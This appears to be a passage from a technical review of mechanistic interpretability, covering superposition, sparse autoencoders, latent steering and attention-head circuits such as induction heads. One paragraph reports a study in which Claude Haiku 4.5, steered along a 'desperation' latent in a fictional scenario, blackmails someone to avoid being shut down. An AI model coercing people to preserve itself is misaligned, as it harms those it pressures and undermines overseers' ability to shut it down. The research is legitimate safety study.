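The toy models show that training can produce superposition, but language models are much more complicated. Elhage and colleagues argued that their results fit what researchers had seen in real networks, such as neurons that have one clear meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active. They expected superposition to occur in real networks too, but were much less sure that features would have the same geometry there.

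Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, looked for a more quantitative test in scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's prediction error as the model grows. They used weight decay to control the amount of superposition in a toy model. With little superposition, the error came from features the model left out, so how it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the model stored every feature and the error came from interference between them. This error fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width, for many different feature frequencies, because the average squared overlap between many vectors in d dimensions is about 1/d.

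They compared this prediction with four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they measured the overlaps between the vectors that produce the tokens' logits. The squared overlaps did shrink roughly as 1/d. After they subtracted the part of the error that doesn't depend on size, the rest fell as 1/d^0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent.

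The overlaps are weak evidence because these models have more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors must overlap unless the model ignores some tokens, and random vectors would show the same 1/d pattern. The exponent is more interesting, but wider models also tend to have more layers, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the error from processing the text falls at a similar rate to the error from storing it. They varied the amount of superposition only in the toy model, and we can learn little from the result about the abstract features in a language model's middle layers.

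A study of rare tasks suggests that small models may leave some things out altogether. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks, modular addition and comparing tokens according to a hidden order. The tasks used an arbitrary set of 100 tokens, so the models couldn't have learned the tasks from the rest of the text. The frequency of the tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one every ten batches.

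The larger models learned the tasks when examples appeared much less often in training than the smaller models needed, and could solve examples they had not seen. Their activations also contained more of the features needed for the tasks, such as the position of each token in the hidden order. Training with one example in every batch worked better than training with 100 examples in every hundredth batch, although the total was the same.

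Huang and colleagues attribute this to forgetting. When a small model trains on a rare task, it learns a little, but updates from ordinary text erase that learning before the task appears again. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured the cosine similarity between updates from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. In the model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 but varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the average was almost zero and the variation was much smaller. This is interference between training updates, unlike the interference in the toy models, which is between features active on the same input.

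Their mathematical model keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, at right angles to each other, so it doesn't use superposition. The features it keeps are those that are common enough and reduce the error most. This resembles the weak superposition regime, but Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are in the strong one. The two accounts may describe different things. Tokens can share dimensions as long as each has its own vector, but a task also needs weights that compute its answer, and training on everything else must not erase them. The experiment covered only two artificial tasks and models of up to 4 billion parameters, so it can't show how much a larger model would leave out.

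## Recovering features from activations

Unlike researchers who build a toy model, those who study a language model start with only its activations. They have to find each feature's direction and how strongly the feature is present on each input.

If features are directions and only a few are active at once, this becomes a well-defined problem. Let D be a matrix with one feature's direction per column, and let z be the list of the features' strengths in an activation vector x. Then:

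x ≈ Dz, with few nonzero entries in z

The task is to find one D for all the activations and a separate z for each of them. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. Barez and colleagues trace it to research from the 1990s that broke natural images down into sparse sums of patterns. These patterns resembled the ones that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

The sparsity assumption is essential because D has more columns than rows. Take a dictionary of three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and the activation (4, 3). There are infinitely many ways to build (4, 3) from these directions, including:

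(4, 3) = 5 × (0.8, 0.6)

(4, 3) = 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1)

Suppose an activation vector could come from the second feature alone or from the first and third features together. A method that favours sparsity picks the second feature, because that explanation uses one direction instead of two. This choice could be wrong, and only other activations can help to settle it. If the first and third features vary independently, the vectors will be spread over the whole region between them, whereas a real second feature will produce many vectors along one line.

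### The sparse autoencoder

Older methods search for the best z separately for every x, which takes too long for billions of activations. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder, which computes z in one step. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) also argues that a more powerful search might recover features that the model itself can't use. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as powerful as one.

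The encoder, the decoder and the loss that training minimises are:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = average over x of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Each entry zᵢ of z is the activation of one latent, and dᵢ, the i-th column of W_dec, is its direction. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂. The second term, an L1 penalty, encourages sparsity by penalising the total strength of the latents, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could halve the penalty by halving every zᵢ and doubling every column, without making anything sparser. Penalising the number of active latents (the L0 penalty) would be more direct, but that number doesn't change when a latent gets slightly weaker, so it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training.

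Training then goes as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activations at one location.
2. Give the decoder random directions and copy them into the encoder.
3. Compute z, x̂ and the loss for a batch of activations, adjust the SAE's weights to lower the loss, and repeat with new batches. The language model itself doesn't change.
4. Look for dead latents, which have stopped activating, and reset them towards activations that the SAE reconstructs badly.
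5. After training, collect the texts that activate each latent and try to work out what they have in common.

The L1 penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose the SAE uses only the second direction for (4, 3), at strength z, and λ is 1. The loss is then (5 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 4.5 instead of 5. The reconstruction is (3.6, 2.7), which has the same direction as (4, 3) but is 10% shorter.

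The encoder can make this worse. Suppose it takes the dot product of (4, 3) with each of the three directions, which gives 4, 5 and 3. All are positive, so ReLU leaves all three latents on. A negative bias can turn off the two false ones, but it also weakens the correct one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) replaced ReLU with TopK, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold and leaves any value above it unchanged.

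| Activation function | Latents computed from 4, 5 and 3 | Reconstruction of (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4, 5, 3 | (8, 6) |
| ReLU with a bias of −4 | 0, 1, 0 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| TopK with k = 1 | 0, 5, 0 | (4, 3) |
| JumpReLU with thresholds of 4.5 | 0, 5, 0 | (4, 3) |

TopK needs no sparsity penalty because k fixes the number of active latents. JumpReLU SAEs use the L0 penalty, which makes the thresholds hard to train because moving one slightly has no effect unless a value lies right next to it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the values in a narrow window around each threshold. If removing those values would raise the reconstruction error by less than λ, training raises the threshold. Otherwise, training lowers the threshold. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents.

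### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues started with about the simplest transformer that has an MLP, a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

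To compare latents with neurons, one of the researchers scored 412 samples of activating text from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the full range of activation strengths because a neuron's extra meanings often appear only at weaker activations. A score above 8 meant that a latent or neuron was quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the scorer couldn't guess what it represented. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

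One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13 per cent of training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. That share rises from 25 per cent when the latent is barely active to 98 per cent when it is strongly active. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and holding it at its maximum made the model write Arabic script after the numbers 1 to 10. No neuron matched the latent, and the one that correlated best with it responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

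Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 soon afterwards.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Location | MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through |
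| Latents | 512 to 131,072 | 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead latents | Not compared here | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% |
| Reconstruction | Kept 79% of the MLP's benefit with 4,096 latents, 94.5% with 131,072 | Explained at least 65% of the variance | As good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |

The measures of reconstruction in the last row are not comparable. Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with the SAE's output, and compared how much this worsened the model's predictions with how much setting the activations to zero did. By a similar measure, the GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2 per cent. Gao and colleagues don't trust this figure, because zeroing the residual stream harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good in comparison. Their alternative measure makes the reconstruction look much worse. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicts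 text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

They also tested whether the latents correspond to concepts that researchers would expect to find. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. Larger dictionaries generally did better. This test only covers features that someone thought to look for.

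### Steering with latents

The latent that became famous responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on mentions of the bridge, in several languages, and it also responds to pictures of the bridge, though the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent at ten times its maximum activation, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic put this version of the model online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* gives examples of the model's typical answers. When asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

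The demonstration shows that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge. It is weaker evidence about the latent's normal role, because ordinary text never activates the latent at ten times its maximum. The latent also responds to things its name doesn't describe. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that other landmarks and similar bridges activate it more weakly, but argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on behaviour.

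A latent for errors in code is more convincing. It responds to a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not to the same typo in English prose. It also responds to division by zero and invalid inputs. Increasing its activation made Claude report an error in correct code. Forcing it to a large negative value made Claude give the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug. The researchers had inferred the latent's meaning from the texts that activated it, so these interventions tested that interpretation independently, although both went beyond the latent's normal range.

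*Scaling Monosemanticity* compared a random sample of SAE latents with every neuron in the earlier layers, to check that the latents weren't simply copies of individual neurons. For 82 per cent of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

### Splitting, absorption and chance

Which latents an SAE finds depends on how many it has. One latent in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco latent became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew.

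Bricken and colleagues don't regard splitting as a serious problem. They suggest that models have clusters of similar features, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster while a large one separates its members. On this view, researchers can choose a dictionary size to suit the detail they need. But Leask and colleagues found that a large dictionary's latents aren't always more basic than a small one's.

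Absorption is more troublesome because it makes a latent's description wrong. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chanin and colleagues in which a latent seems to respond to words that start with S but doesn't activate on "short", where a latent for that word activates instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is s + c, where s and c are perpendicular unit vectors, s represents starting with S, and c represents everything specific to the word. A dictionary with separate latents for s and c needs both, for an L1 penalty of 2. If the "short" latent points along s + c instead, it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own, with a penalty of about 1.41. TopK and JumpReLU don't remove the incentive, since they also favour using fewer latents.

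Researchers can detect absorption by training a linear probe for the property a latent seems to detect, then looking for inputs where the probe responds but the latent doesn't. If another active latent points partly along the probe's direction, it has probably absorbed the property. This method only works for properties that researchers can already label. If a latent supposedly detects something like deception, the cases it misses might be the important ones.

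The latents an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data with different seeds, and according to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the latents stay the same. Common, clear latents tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Bricken and colleagues had found a near-copy of their Arabic latent, with a correlation of 0.91, in a second transformer trained from a different seed, but Arabic script is an unusually clear-cut property. Broad groups of latents seem more stable than individual latents, so claims about groups are safer.

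### What the dictionaries miss

Even the largest dictionaries leave out part of the activations. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, and it fit much better with a constant term for error that remains however many latents the SAE has. Extrapolating the formula gives a remaining error of about 20 per cent of the variance when 32 latents are active at a time. The researchers aren't sure of the cause. The error could be noise, or it could have a structure that sums of a few fixed directions can't capture efficiently.

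Some of what the dictionaries miss is meaningful. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in the 34-million dictionary. Concepts that were more common in the training data were more likely to have their own latents. The researchers estimate from this pattern that a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to include one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

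A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own, because several latents can identify it together. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City, but someone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent wouldn't find one.

### Interpretable latents in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether easily interpreted latents show that an SAE has found what the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. Another language model wrote a description of each latent, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens activated it.

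In many cases, especially in the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. In a control experiment that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance. One possible explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network passes on. A latent that responds only to the word "file" is easy to describe, but finding one doesn't show that the network has learned anything about files.

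In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas latents in the random models remained specific to one or a few tokens in every layer. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many single-token latents but few others that made sense. The SAEs did find something in the trained models that was missing from the random ones, but the usual scores are a poor way to show it.

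In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data before testing SAEs with some parts made random. The artificial data had 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained 71 per cent of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them very common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong.

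This is a hard test, because guaranteeing accurate linear readings of so many features would take about 2,100 dimensions by Vompa's formula for random directions. But when all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so crowding alone doesn't explain the other methods' failure.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping each latent's direction close to its random starting point. These SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones, scoring 0.88 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The causal editing test checks whether changing latents can, for example, make the model say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.

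However, "close" allowed a cosine similarity as low as 0.8, or an angle of 37 degrees. Latents with that much freedom could still learn a good deal. Each can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Fixing the directions completely is a stricter test, and it lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. But the best single latent still classified text with 70 per cent accuracy. With 73,728 latents to choose from, one is likely to match a given category by luck. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

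### Simple baselines and current use

Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by testing whether SAEs are useful in practice. In two 2025 studies cited by Korznikov and colleagues, simple methods that work directly on the activations did better than SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues examined probing, and Wu and colleagues examined practical uses including steering.

These methods have an advantage over SAEs because they use labelled examples of the concept. An SAE is trained without a target concept, so it has to divide its latents among everything in the training text. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend probes and other supervised methods when the concept is known in advance, and SAEs for discovering concepts that nobody has thought to label. This division is reasonable, but it makes SAEs harder to evaluate, because there is no simple baseline for discovery.

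SAEs are still widely used for that purpose in late 2026. The June edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how the company uses them in safety research. Researchers take transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, check which latents are active, and look for signs of things like distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use the same latents to monitor other transcripts.

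Two practical difficulties are that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, and that many of these concern syntax or particular words. Anthropic therefore tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before training the SAE. In one example, an assistant wrongly answers that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about numbers and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the averaged SAE's latents the better description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. They were worse for telling turns apart, with 74 per cent accuracy against 95 per cent for the ordinary SAE, because they lose the specific words.

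Outside the companies, *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) uses TopK SAEs to study how language models reason. Google has released SAEs for its Gemma 3 models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announces a public benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features, which anyone can use to test how many of those features a new kind of SAE recovers.

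### Two latents for "green"

An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activations, regardless of how later layers use them. A latent can therefore match a pattern in the text perfectly and still have no effect on the model's answer. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether a latent is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, and whether it affects anything else.

A study by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in the May edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that a latent's description can be misleading without such tests. Its latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but predicts the outputs of MLPs instead of reconstructing activations. Researchers interpret these latents in the same way as those of an SAE. When the model is asked for the colour of grass in one word, two latents activate that both respond to "green" and similar contexts and directly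 raise the scores of words for green. Inhibiting one of them changes the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other leaves it unchanged.

The two latents differ in which later latents they influence. The one that matters connects to latents for naming colours, including one that makes the model output "green". The other connects mainly to latents for writing colours as hexadecimal (hex) codes, which suggested that it should matter when the model is asked for a hex code. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green and inhibited this latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

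To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the latents by how likely each was to be the causal one, and varied the information it received. The downstream connections were virtual weights, adjusted for how often the two latents are active together. In the results below, a score of 0 means the causal latent always came first, and 1 means it always came last.

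| Information about each latent | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it directly favours | 0.446 |
| Texts that activate it most, plus its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Random guessing would average 0.5, so the activating texts, the standard way to interpret a latent, were almost useless here, partly because the researchers had chosen latents that looked alike. The downstream connections helped more than the favoured tokens did. Even with all the information, Claude was often wrong, and ten groups are too few to estimate the improvement precisely.

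The same problem arose with latents related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers used a fictional scenario in which the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, which it normally refuses to do. Only one candidate latent had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only that latent made the model blackmail someone when the researchers increased its activation. Like other steering results, this doesn't show that the latent is responsible when a model chooses blackmail without steering.

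## Circuits made of attention heads and neurons

The two latents for "green" differed mainly in their connections to later latents. Circuit researchers study connections like these. In transformers, they began with the parts already in the architecture, mainly attention heads and MLPs, because this let them look for circuits without finding the features first.

We can draw a model as a graph in which each node is a part of the model, and an edge joins two parts if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph that carries out some behaviour, together with a claim about what each part does. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that the behaviour has no formal definition of its own. Researchers represent it with a dataset of prompts and answers, so a circuit for "addition"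 is a circuit for the sums in that dataset.

A list of important parts is much less informative than an account of how they work together. Ablation might show that heads A and B both matter for a task, but not whether A feeds B or the two work separately. The list also doesn't let us predict how the model will handle a new kind of prompt. If we claim instead that A detects a repeated name and that B uses A's signal to ignore that name, we can predict that the model will do worse when every name in the prompt is repeated.

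### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices, for its queries, keys, values and output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues show that these matrices only matter in pairs. If we leave out biases and a constant scaling factor, a head at position i computes:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

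Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and A(i, j) is the share of attention that position j gets after the softmax. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines which positions the head attends to, and the output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head adds to the stream from those positions.

Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with one or two layers and no MLPs. In a one-layer model, they could multiply these matrices by the embedding and output matrices to get two tables with an entry for every pair of tokens. The tables are readable, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each has 2.5 billion entries.

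The split between looking and copying also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose one head helps the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key table makes the head look back at "keep" from either "in" or "at". The output-value table then raises the scores of "mind" and "bay", but it has no access to the word the head is looking from, so the head must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

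In a model with more layers, a later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. Using it in the queries or keys, called query or key composition, changes where the later head attends. Using it in the values, called value composition, changes what information the later head moves, and the two heads then behave like one. For example, if each head copies information from the previous token, together they copy it from two tokens back. To estimate how strongly two heads compose, the researchers multiplied the first head's W_OV by the relevant matrix of the second and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices.

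### The induction head

Induction heads are the best-known case of key composition. They continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the first two tokens of a passage are "Mrs" and "Dursley", and the ninth is "Mrs" again. The model should now predict "Dursley":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at position 2 looks at position 1 and writes into the stream, in effect, "the token before this one is Mrs".
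2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 9 computes a query from the current token, "Mrs". Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 matches.
3. The induction head looks at position 2, copies "Dursley" and raises its logit.

If the matching key gets a score of 6 and the other eight positions get 0, the softmax assigns 98 per cent of the attention to position 2. A single head couldn't do this in an ordinary transformer. Its score for position 2 depends only on the vectors at positions 2 and 9, and the vector at position 2 contains no information about its neighbour until another head adds it.

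*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second method in GPT-2. An early head at position 9 finds the first "Mrs" and copies its position. The induction head then adds one to that position in its query and attends to the token there.

Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads cause most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads appeared during the same period. The models also got better at predicting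 repeated phrases and worse at predicting phrases that broke an earlier pattern. In a passage from *Harry Potter*, for example, they became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

Two experiments suggest that this isn't a coincidence. In the first, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which removed the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models, which otherwise show hardly any in-context learning, then developed it, and two-layer models developed it earlier. In the second, they removed heads one at a time from trained models. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

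The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers didn't run these ablations on them. Other kinds of composing heads might form at the same time and produce much of the in-context learning. But some induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters do more than literal copying. One of them attends from a word in a French sentence to the matching place in an earlier English version.

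More recent evidence supports the basic mechanism, at least for copying. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for the circuits that repeat random words. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern belonged to the core that the circuits shared. The weights of these heads also composed more strongly with earlier previous-token heads than the weights of other heads in the same layers did.

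### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small. They gave the model prompts that stop just before a name, for instance "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should choose "Mary", the indirect object, over "John", the subject. It did so 99.3 per cent of the time, and the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one.

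One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this:

| Heads | Where they look | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | From the word after the first "John" back to "John" | Mark that word as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | From the second "John" to the first | Signal that the name is repeated, and where |
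| Induction | From the second "John" to the word after the first | Send the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | From the last word to the second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | From the last word to "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | From the last word to various names | Replace the name movers if someone removes them |

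The researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, which tests one connection at a time. The replacement values came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repeated name. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 pushed the output strongly towards "Mary", and on average they gave that name 59 per cent of their attention.

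To check that these name movers copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's W_OV and converted the results into token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score of whichever name they attended to. Wang and colleagues guess that these negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

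The name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John" because of a signal from four S-inhibition heads. The researchers found these heads by patching only what other heads contribute to the name movers' queries. Without the usual signal from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The signal contains both the name and the position to avoid, and the position matters more.

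The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position information in these heads' output, the logit difference fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the names had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The induction heads in this circuit supply a position instead of predicting a repeated word, so we can't infer a head's role in a particular circuit from its usual job alone.

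The biggest surprise was that removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads began to copy the name. Wang and colleagues included the eight strongest of these backup heads in the circuit. Before the removal, four of them already behaved much like name movers, while the others attended equally to both names or more to "John". The researchers suspect that the model learned this redundancy because training randomly switched off parts of it.

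### Scoring a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests. Let F be the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit with every head outside it ablated.

- **Faithfulness:** F(C) should be close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference.
- **Completeness:** the circuit and the model should stay similar when we remove the same heads, K, from both. The gap between F(C without K) and F(M without K) should be small for every choice of K.
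- **Minimality:** every head should make a difference after the removal of some set of other heads. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value.

The completeness criterion is meant to detect backup mechanisms missing from a circuit. If either of two mechanisms can produce the answer, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, while the model still works using the other one.

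The indirect-object circuit did well on this test when the researchers chose K at random or removed one class of heads at a time. But when they searched for the worst K, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore leaves out something important, and the sets of heads found by this search had no obvious interpretation.

The researchers also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but random removals easily showed that it was incomplete. Anyone comparing the two circuits on faithfulness alone would therefore have chosen the worse explanation. Both scores also depend on the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. GPT-2 small can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, and the circuit doesn't explain what they contribute.

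The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it prefer "John" more often. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred "John" from 0.7 per cent to 23.4 per cent. An extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, as Wang and colleagues admit, but a list of 26 important heads, with no account of what they do, would not have suggested it.

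### Automated discovery

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with a method called ACDC. It starts with the whole graph and tests one edge at a time, replacing the activation sent along that edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

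ACDC has to run the model for every edge it considers. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410m when the nodes are heads and MLPs. Their extraction work took about 736 GPU-hours, though their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Moving the threshold to the next value they tried made a circuit two to three times larger or smaller.

Attribution patching is much cheaper because it estimates the effect of every edge at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score for an edge from part u to part v as

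score(u → v) = (x_u − x′_u) · ∂L/∂x_v

where x_u is u's output on the clean prompt, x′_u is its output on the corrupted one, and L measures performance on the task. The gradient shows how fast L changes as v's input changes. Multiplying it by the size of the change gives an estimate of the edge's effect, and one forward and one backward pass provide everything needed to score the whole graph.

The estimate is wrong when the effect isn't linear. Suppose u sends 5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and v passes on its input only up to a maximum of 1. Patching the edge would lower v's output from 1 to 0. But at an input of 5, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and so is the score. A method called EAP-IG averages the gradient over many points between 0 and 5. The gradient is 1 for inputs below 1 and 0 for inputs above 1, so the average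 is 0.2 and the score is 5 × 0.2 = 1, which matches the actual drop in v's output.

Even this improved version, EAP-IG, did badly in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer 88 to 96 per cent of the time, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size did so 2 to 15 per cent of the time. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to reach half the full model's accuracy. One likely reason is that it ranks each edge separately, so the top edges may not join up into a working path. But neither method is clearly more accurate across tasks. Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that a version of EAP-IG had the best average score on MIB, a 2025 benchmark with several tasks, and Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default.

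Both methods produce only a subgraph. A circuit, as defined above, also includes an account of what the subgraph's parts do, which researchers still have to supply.

### The score depends on the test

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, a researcher has to replace the activations outside it with other values, which is called ablation, and the choice of values can change the result. Wang and colleagues used averages because zeros gave noisy results. Seth and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues in which a different ablation reversed the ranking of circuit discovery methods. This makes scores from different papers hard to compare.

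Bayat Makou and colleagues show how large the effect can be in Pythia-410m. They started with the edges that all their circuits shared and measured how much accuracy improved when they added the edges specific to one circuit. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points when they ablated the rest of the model with values from corrupted prompts and by 36 points when they used averages. It rose by 0.1 points when they used zeros, because the model barely worked.

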